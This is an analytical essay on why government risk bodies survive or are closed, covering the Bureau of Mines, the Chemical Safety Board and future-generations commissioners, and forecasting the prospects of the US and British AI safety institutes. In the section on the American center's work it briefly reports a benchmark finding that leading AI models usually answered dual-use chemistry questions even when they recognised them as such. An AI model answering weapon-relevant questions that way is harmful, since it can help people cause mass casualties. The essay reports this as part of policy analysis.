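OTA and the pandemic office had weak constituencies, but this does not prove that a strong one would have saved them. We also need to look at agencies that survived, preferably ones that faced the same opponents at the same time.

In 1995, the Interior Department had three such agencies: the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the US Geological Survey. House Republicans looking for savings after the 1994 election considered abolishing all three. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines but kept the Geological Survey and merged the National Biological Service into it.

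Congress had created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 after a run of disasters, including an explosion in Monongah, West Virginia, that killed more than 360 miners. For decades the bureau both inspected mines and studied how to make them safer. In the 1970s the government moved the inspectors out, eventually to the Labor Department, leaving the bureau with research and statistics. When it closed, about 1,000 people lost their jobs. But Congress kept the research on miners' health and safety, which both mining companies and unions could use. That research ended up in the agency that studies workplace safety, and the Geological Survey took over the mineral statistics.

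The National Biological Service was only two years old in 1995. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt had set it up by taking biologists from the department's other bureaus, which therefore had little reason to defend it. Landowners also opposed it because they feared its scientists would find endangered species on their property, leading to restrictions. The House passed a bill in 1993 to give the service a legal basis, with limits on surveys of private land, but the Senate never did.

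The Geological Survey had far more users. It mapped the country and monitored earthquakes and volcanoes. State and local governments helped pay for its stream gauges, which they used for water supply and flood warnings. Earthquakes had also struck Los Angeles in January 1994 and Kobe, Japan, a year later, so members of Congress had recent reminders of what the Survey was for.

The Bureau of Mines was 85 years old and had a statute, so neither age nor legal basis can explain why the Survey survived and the bureau did not. A better explanation is that the two agencies had different users, which also fits which parts of the bureau Congress kept. But the Survey was also much larger, which could explain its survival too, and it's easy to identify an agency's powerful allies once you know it survived. If Congress had closed the Survey instead, someone could now credit the mining industry with saving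 the bureau.

### Six attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board is a better test because its opponents have repeatedly tried to close it. The board investigates explosions, fires and leaks at industrial sites and recommends ways to prevent them. It can't issue rules or fines, and its budget is only $14 million a year. Congress authorized it in 1990, but it did not open until 1998.

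Donald Trump proposed eliminating the Chemical Safety Board in his first budget, in 2017. The House Appropriations Committee, which Republicans controlled, proposed $11 million for it instead, according to Safety+Health's *House committee proposes funding to preserve Chemical Safety Board*. Trump has repeated his proposal in every budget he has submitted since. The sixth attempt is for fiscal 2027, so the board requests $0 in its *Budget Request FY 2027*.

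The White House justified eliminating the board by calling it an "unconstitutional independent agency" and saying it duplicated the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*).

The constitutional argument is a weak reason to close the board, because courts would probably leave the board in place even if its members lost their protection from removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

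The complaint about duplication has some basis, since both regulators also investigate accidents. But they do so mainly to enforce their own rules, and someone also needs to ask whether those rules were good enough. The board has addressed several of its recommendations to these same two regulators, which the White House says could replace it.

The board is also defended by an unusual mix of groups. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the board (*Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*). ICWUC, a chemical workers' union, thanked members who had pressed congressional staff to fund it (*CSB Funding*). IHMM, which certifies hazardous-materials professionals, describes its own lobbying for the board in *Chemical Safety Board Funding*.

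The industry has reason to defend the board that investigates it. A company can learn from an explosion at a competitor's plant, and the board can't fine anyone. Its reports help plant managers in their ordinary work, even if their own plant never has a disaster. Few readers outside Congress got that kind of everyday help from OTA's reports.

For fiscal 2026, the House proposed $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board and the Senate proposed $14.4 million. Congress settled on $14 million, and the final votes were 397 to 28 and 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Those margins overstate the board's popularity because members were voting on a package of spending bills for many agencies, but they suggest that hardly anyone in Congress was willing to fight to close it.

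On May 26, 2026, a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board sent investigators, and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the area's Democratic representative, called on the administration to fund the board. She sits on the House Appropriations Committee, which was about to consider a bill that would cut the board's funding to $8 million, according to the committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved the bill 35 to 27 on June 3.

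Congress did not finish its regular spending bills before the fiscal year began in October. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reports that Trump signed a temporary measure in early September that keeps agencies open through December 11. The board was therefore still open in early December, but it needed Congress to act again within days to stay open. It was also still producing findings. PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) says the board reported in August that the Longview tank had been judged unfit for service before it failed.

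The board's supporters have had much less success keeping its seats filled. It should have five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms. Only one new member joined during Trump's first term, and a backlog of investigations built up that the board did not clear until December 2023. By mid-2026 three of the five seats were empty, and Joe Biden had nominated both remaining members. Members have to approve each investigation report, so without enough of them the board could keep its budget and still be unable to finish its work.

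The board may also be an unusually favorable case. Serious chemical accidents happen every year, usually in the district of some member of Congress, and each one gives the board something to do. A body that prepares for a disaster nobody has seen before has no regular accidents to remind legislators why it is needed.

### Offices for people not yet born

Future generations can't lobby or vote, so a few countries have appointed an official to speak for them.

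| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commissioner took office | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 |
| Strongest power | Asking parliament for time to prepare an opinion on a bill | Intervening in court cases and seeking a halt to decisions that threatened the environment | Publishing recommendations that public bodies must answer |
| What happened | No new commissioner after 2006; parliament repealed the law in 2010 | Became part of a general ombudsman's office in 2012 | Still operating |

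Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations at the urging of Yosef Lapid, leader of the secular party Shinui. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in most fields, but not defense or foreign affairs. Because bills often had to pass by a deadline, his requests for more time amounted to a threat of delay. Some Knesset members complained about the commission's cost and resented an outsider interfering in their work.

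Shoham's term ended in 2006, the same year Shinui lost all its seats. The Knesset did not appoint a successor, and four years later it abolished the empty post, which was easier than dismissing a commissioner who could still object.

Hungary's office began with more outside support. Environmental groups had campaigned for it for years before parliament created it in 2007. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, became the first commissioner and investigated complaints from the public. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution by itself. In 2012 the commissioner became a deputy to a single ombudsman for fundamental rights, with less independence. The deputy still works on behalf of future generations, so much of the mandate survived, but the environmental groups could not keep the office separate against such a large majority.

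The Welsh commissioner has weaker powers. Under a 2015 law, ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can advise and review these bodies but can't block their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped a plan for a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The government cited the cost and environmental damage, so it's hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered.

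The evidence is mixed on whether offices that can only advise are easier to tolerate than offices with the power to obstruct, which make enemies. The Chemical Safety Board fits this idea, but OTA was closed even though it had no power to obstruct anyone. Greasley and Hanretty found that British advisory bodies were more likely to end than those with executive powers.

It may matter more that the Welsh law gave duties to dozens of other bodies. If a later government closed the commissioner's office, those duties would remain until someone changed the law, and officials would still have the procedures and staff to carry them out. The simplest explanation, though, is political luck. Labour led every Welsh government from 1999 until the election of May 2026, so the office's opponents never led the government during its first ten years. Three offices in three countries are too few to tell these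 explanations apart.

### Does it help to adapt?

An agency without strong supporters might change what it does to please a new government. Scholars who study businesses have found that big changes can be dangerous, because they are expensive and disrupt routines that people rely on, though scholars of government often assume that organizations must adapt to survive.

Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, using 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which ended. For each year, they compared an agency's statement of purpose in the government manual with the previous year's. They called a change proactive if it came a year or two before Congress passed a law affecting the agency, and reactive if it came a year or two after.

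Changing an agency's mission had no measurable effect on its risk of termination, but the timing of the change mattered. A proactive change was associated with about four times the risk with a two-year gap, and more than seven times the risk with a one-year gap. A reactive change two years after a law was associated with a risk about 88% lower, although that estimate is very imprecise. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for a clear order and then follow it. They suggest that an unprompted change attracts attention and makes politicians think something is wrong.

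The same trouble could lead to the new mission, the law and the closure, because an agency that is already losing support has reason to rewrite its mission, and Congress has reason to pass a law about it. Boin and colleagues did not measure political support, though they acknowledge that it could matter. Proactive changes also occurred in only about 1% of the years they studied. The finding is hard to use as advice because an agency can't know when it changes its mission whether Congress will pass a law about the agency in the next two years.

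The study also provides little evidence about agencies that adapt to a new president, because it measured timing against acts of Congress. In one extra check that included changes of party, agencies had a 58% lower risk of termination under a president of the other party, whereas Lewis found a 67% higher risk. Differences between the samples may explain some of this disagreement. Boin and colleagues left out bureaus inside departments and included the New Deal agencies, many of which Democrats closed themselves once the Depression or the war was over. The disagreement is still a reason to be less confident that a hostile president endangers every kind of agency.

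Size had a clearer effect. Agencies with budgets in the smallest quarter were about three times as likely to end as larger ones, and most offices that only study or warn about rare disasters are small. (The study's data have some oddities. By its own rules an agency ends when a larger one absorbs it, yet it lists FEMA as still in existence in 2011.)

Early adaptation sometimes works, as it did at FEMA. James Lee Witt turned FEMA away from civil defense before Congress repealed the civil defense law, and the agency was stronger afterward. The change weakened preparation for nuclear war, which had few defenders once the Cold War was over.

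## What the record predicts for government AI safety bodies

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each set up an institute to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Both countries have since changed their governing party, so the two institutes provide early evidence of whether AI bodies will fare as older risk agencies did.

### The American center

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute without a law from Congress and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. AI companies shared their models with the institute voluntarily.

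Members of Congress tried and failed to write the AI Safety Institute into law in 2024. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill, planned another attempt in February 2025 (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). By then Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and nobody outside the administration knew whether the institute would last.

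The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president, but with a new name and mission statement, as MeriTalk notes. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks and act as the AI industry's main contact in government. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

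The center has also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days after he started as director, because of his ties to Anthropic, an AI company that had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also run the center since then.

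In June 2026 officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center had not resumed publishing in November, and its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gives the center's budget as $10 million a year.

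Later in June, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a new bill from Obernolte, H.R. 9363, that would write the center into law. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute inside its technology department, also without a new law. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse.

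Most of its research continued. It studies whether AI models could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or attack computer systems, and whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Five months after the renaming, it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its annual budget is about eight times the American center's, according to ABC News.

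### The argument from precedent

Someone who expects trouble for these bodies could argue from the history of older agencies:

1. A change of governing party endangers bodies that prepare for rare disasters.
2. AI safety bodies resemble those bodies.
3. What happened to OTA, FEMA and the White House pandemic offices is typical.
4. Agencies end about as often under present law as they did in the past.

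If this is true, a government AI body will probably lose its organization, its staff or its original task within a few years after its creators lose power.

### How much a change of party explains

The main evidence that a change of party endangers agencies is Lewis's finding that their risk of termination is 67% higher under a president of the other party, though Greasley and Hanretty found no such effect in Britain. Both AI institutes outlasted a change of party, but this is weak evidence against the danger, because an agency would have an 87% chance of lasting two years even if a hostile president raised its annual risk of termination from 4% to 6.7%.

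The timing of the American center's troubles is more informative. Its first renaming and new mission came within five months of the change of president. But the firing of Burns, the halt in publication and the second renaming came more than a year after the inauguration, under the same president and commerce secretary. Gizmodo describes the halt as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review AI models and how much the public should see. Similarly, the pandemic directorate survived Trump's arrival in 2017 and ended only after John Bolton arrived a year later.

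Party also doesn't reliably predict who supports the center. A Democratic administration created it, but its main champion in the House is a Republican. Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 with one Democrat and three other Republicans (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). In June 2026, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the center publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

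A change of party probably adds some risk, but mostly in the first few months. After that, rival officials in the same government seem to have been a greater threat to the center than the change of party.

### Do AI bodies resemble the older ones?

The American center looks a lot like the pandemic office. It is small, it can't give orders, and some of the harms it studies have never happened. Boin and colleagues found that small agencies were more likely to end.

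One difference is that the government wants to know, for its own security, what AI models can do. Officials need to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's computers, and how American models compare with Chinese ones. In a letter, Senator Budd's office praised the center for making such comparisons in public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, read Trump's June order as an attempt to reconcile a dislike of regulation with the recognition that the government could not ignore AI's risks to national security.

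This makes it likely that some part of the government will keep testing AI models, though not necessarily this center. The intelligence agencies could do much of the testing. PYMNTS reports that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, it did not name the center among the agencies involved.

AI companies are another source of support that OTA never had. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and backing, according to ABC News. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, has worked with the center since February 2025 and wants to do more. A company can benefit from government testing because the government knows more about weapons, and because customers may trust a federal result more than the company's own. The Chemical Safety Board has similar support from the chemical industry.

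That support might not survive if the center gained real power, since companies may like a government tester mainly because working with it is voluntary. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a wider draft bill that would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop. Developers would have to report accidents to the center and accept audits by outside organizations licensed by the center, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the audits and the demands for data.

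AI also gets far more public attention than pandemic planning does in a normal year. ABC News describes growing public anxiety about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) getting out of control. In November 2026, members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Public attention faded quickly after COVID-19, so the center's supporters should not rely on it too much. But if AI incidents keep happening, they may remind politicians of the center's purpose, as regular chemical accidents do for the Chemical Safety Board.

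Attention to AI can also produce rivals to existing bodies, because a president who wants to look active can start something new instead of strengthening what is already there. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

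The comparison with the pandemic office is fair for the center as an organization but much weaker for its work, which has powerful users inside and outside government.

### Are the famous cases typical?

A list of famous cases probably overstates the danger, because small risk bodies that quietly survive for decades get much less attention. Lewis's data probably understate it, because they leave out very small offices.

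The White House pandemic posts show how large the gap could be. Between 1998 and 2025, presidents created or restored such a post four times, and abolished, merged or emptied it four times. It existed for about 16 years in total, so the White House lost it about once every four years that it existed, or 25% a year, compared with Lewis's average of 3.9% for all agencies.

The 25% figure is certainly too high for an ordinary small office, because the pandemic posts are famous partly for disappearing so often. The American AI center's risk probably falls between that of the pandemic posts and that of the agencies on Lewis's list. The center belongs to NIST, a science agency founded in 1901, which makes it safer than a team of White House aides. But it is one unit of NIST, so it would probably have been too small for Lewis's list.

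### What present law changes

The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* matters little here, because the government could always remove the leaders of both AI institutes. Lewis's estimates for offices created by executive action should therefore still be fairly reliable. His estimates for agencies created by statute are more doubtful, because they come from a period when presidents usually spent the money Congress approved. A statute protects an agency less if a president can let its funding expire or leave its top job empty.

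Obernolte's bill would also leave a lot to the administration. Under the version in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026):

- The commerce secretary must set up the center within 60 days and appoint a director within three months.
- The director has no fixed term and does not need the Senate's approval.
- The director "may" publish the center's evaluations, but needs a company's consent to publish information that the company supplied.
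- The center cannot regulate anyone, and no government may use a company's information to regulate the activity it concerns.
- The White House must include the director in its interagency discussions of AI policy.
- The law authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, and the whole section expires five years after enactment.

The bill improves on the pandemic office's law by setting a deadline for appointing a director. But it would make publication optional, so the halt that began in June 2026 would be legal under it. The commerce secretary would at least have to report to two committees of Congress every year on the center's budget and on new AI capabilities that could affect security.

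Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person limit on experts hired under special pay rules. The $20 million would only be an authorization. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026 and would have to vote for more.

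The expiry date is a bigger weakness. Temporary agencies ended much sooner in Lewis's data, although planned end dates made no clear difference among the New Deal organizations. An expiry date could help if it led Congress to review the center and give it more power. But if Congress was busy or divided when the date arrived, the center could lose its legal basis without a vote to close it.

### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

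Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which ends unified government and should make formal closure less likely.

Lewis's method also produces an odd result here. The new Democratic House would count as hostile to the center because Republicans held the House when the Biden administration created it, but leading Democrats want more federal testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal testing role.

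The new majorities can offer the center more money and question officials about why it stopped publishing. They could also add a publication requirement to a spending bill that the president needs. But they can't choose the center's director or stop its experts from resigning, and to enact any law they would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. The White House emptied the pandemic office without a vote in Congress, and it could do the same to the center under a Democratic Congress, though officials would face harder questions at hearings.

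### How the American center's work changed

The center is still open and has a budget, and some of its work has continued through every change of name. Its partnership with Scale AI began when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. On October 28, 2026, Scale published the partnership's first test, DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 leading AI models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized this kind of question. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the government chose the test's subject.

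| | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Testing AI models and writing guidelines for safe development | Testing for national security risks, comparing American and Chinese models, and helping industry | Testing models before release under a White House framework |
| Reports on models | Public | Public until June 2026 | Still halted in November 2026 |
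| Control | NIST | NIST, with White House officials involved from about April 2026 | NIST on paper, the White House informally |

The change of subject is the less important part of this reorientation. A team that studies whether a model could help a terrorist make a weapon does much the same work whether its field is called "safety" or "security". But the center did drop some topics. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness.

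The change of audience is more serious. When the center published its results, a hospital choosing an AI system or a senator writing a bill could use them. If only the White House sees the results, they can still affect the president's decisions, but no one else learns of the risks, and an administration can ignore the results without public embarrassment.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model helped design a poison might teach people to make one, and companies may share more with a tester that keeps its findings confidential. But neither reason requires the center to stop publishing, because it could leave out the dangerous details. Britain also changed its institute's name and priorities, though its reorientation was much milder, and the institute continued to publish afterward, including a report on trends in AI abilities in December 2025.

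The word "security" in a body's name is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen to its work. The two governments changed their vocabulary in similar ways in 2025, but within 18 months only one of their institutes was publishing. Knowing who receives a body's results is more useful for predicting what will happen to it.

Reorientation might still help the center survive, but the adaptation study by Boin and colleagues offers little guidance on this. It timed mission changes against acts of Congress, and no law prompted the changes at either AI institute.

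### A forecast for the organization

Lewis's survival formula gives a new office created by executive action roughly a 49% chance of reaching ten years, because (ln 10 − 2.26)/1.39 is about 0.03.

The American center's prospects are better because it is already three years old and has passed some of the riskiest years. By the same formula, about 80% of such offices reach three years, so the chance that an office that has reached three years will reach ten is 0.49/0.80, or about 61%.

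| Office | Chance of reaching ten years |
|---|---|
| New, created by executive action | 49% |
| Three years old, created by executive action | 61% |
| New, created by statute | 63% |
| Three years old, created by statute | 71% |

The 61% covers seven more years and the 63% covers ten, so a fairer comparison is between the two three-year-old offices, where a statute adds about ten percentage points. Lewis's estimate of the benefit of a statute is imprecise. Even if his figure for executive offices were exact, a new statutory office's chance of survival could be from about 50% to 70%.

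The formula, which does not account for who is president, gives the center an 84% chance of lasting until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Raising the hazard by 67% for a president of the other party lowers this to about 75%. That is probably a little too low, because the 84% already reflects some years when Lewis's agencies faced hostile presidents.

The center's tiny budget lowers its odds of survival, and support from companies and both parties in Congress raises them. Nobody can add up these effects precisely, but a chance of between one-half and two-thirds that the center will still exist as a separate organization in November 2033 seems reasonable.

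Lewis studied only American agencies, so the formula should not be used for the British institute. At Greasley and Hanretty's average hazard of 7.4% a year, a British body has about a 58% chance of lasting another seven years. That rate includes name changes, though, so it overstates the risk that the institute will cease to exist.

### Separate forecasts for the name and the mandate

These percentages cover only the organization's survival, not its work. By Lewis's standard, the American center has survived since 2023. It would still count as a success in the formula if it lost its last chemist and never tested another model.

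The name is the part of the center least likely to last. The center has had three names in three years, and Obernolte's bill would give it a fourth, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Renaming a body is easy and lets a government claim its predecessor's work. The Washington Examiner already describes the center as Lutnick's creation, though he only renamed it. That may help the center under Trump, but a body that gets a new name every year or two will struggle to build a reputation that would make politicians hesitate to close it.

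The center's mandate is harder to forecast because it has never been in law. It comes from instructions that the president or the commerce secretary can quickly rewrite. The center's subject is also unsettled, since Trump's September order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

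A task can end while the organization continues, or continue after the organization has gone. The chance that a task continues is therefore:

P(task) = P(center survives) × P(task, if it survives) + P(center closes) × P(task, if it closes)

Suppose the center has a 61% chance of surviving until 2033. The government has its own strong reasons to test AI models for help with weapons and hacking, so assume a 90% chance that it tests them if the center survives and a 60% chance if the center closes. The overall chance of testing is then 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.6, or about 78%, which is higher than the center's chance of surviving.

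Publishing independent results on American companies' models has less support in government. If the chances of publication are 40% with the center and 15% without it, the overall chance is only about 30%. All four of these percentages are guesses, and a more optimistic reader could easily defend higher ones for publication. But almost any plausible guesses would give the two tasks quite different prospects, even though the same small group used to do both.

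H.R. 9363 would improve the prospects of some tasks more than others. It would codify the tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The House Science Committee added the study of AI systems that do AI research by themselves, which matters to people who worry about losing control of AI. A member proposed adding child safety assessments but withdrew the amendment.

### Is it good for the center to be close to the White House?

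In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said the center had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department and needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions.

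That argument is serious because a warning is useless if nobody with power reads it, and the head of a small unit at NIST cannot easily get a cabinet secretary's attention. ABC News reports that some people also expect the move to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. FEMA did some of its best work in the 1990s, when its director was close to Bill Clinton.

Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such institutions. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would find it hard to know because the center doesn't publish its reports.

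The White House has also been secretive about the tests. It finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

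A security mission involves a similar trade-off. It gives the center a purpose that both parties accept, and it may persuade Congress to pay for more experts. But other work can suffer, as preparation for hurricanes did after FEMA joined Homeland Security. An AI center that mainly watches China and hackers could neglect accidents. The British institute, which has a much larger budget, has avoided this so far and continues to research the risk of losing control of AI.

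The AI center's survival depends a lot on where its experts work when Trump leaves office in January 2029. The pandemic office lost most of its staff when Biden left. If the AI center's senior people are working at the White House by then, it could lose them the same way. Career employees at NIST would normally stay through the change of president.
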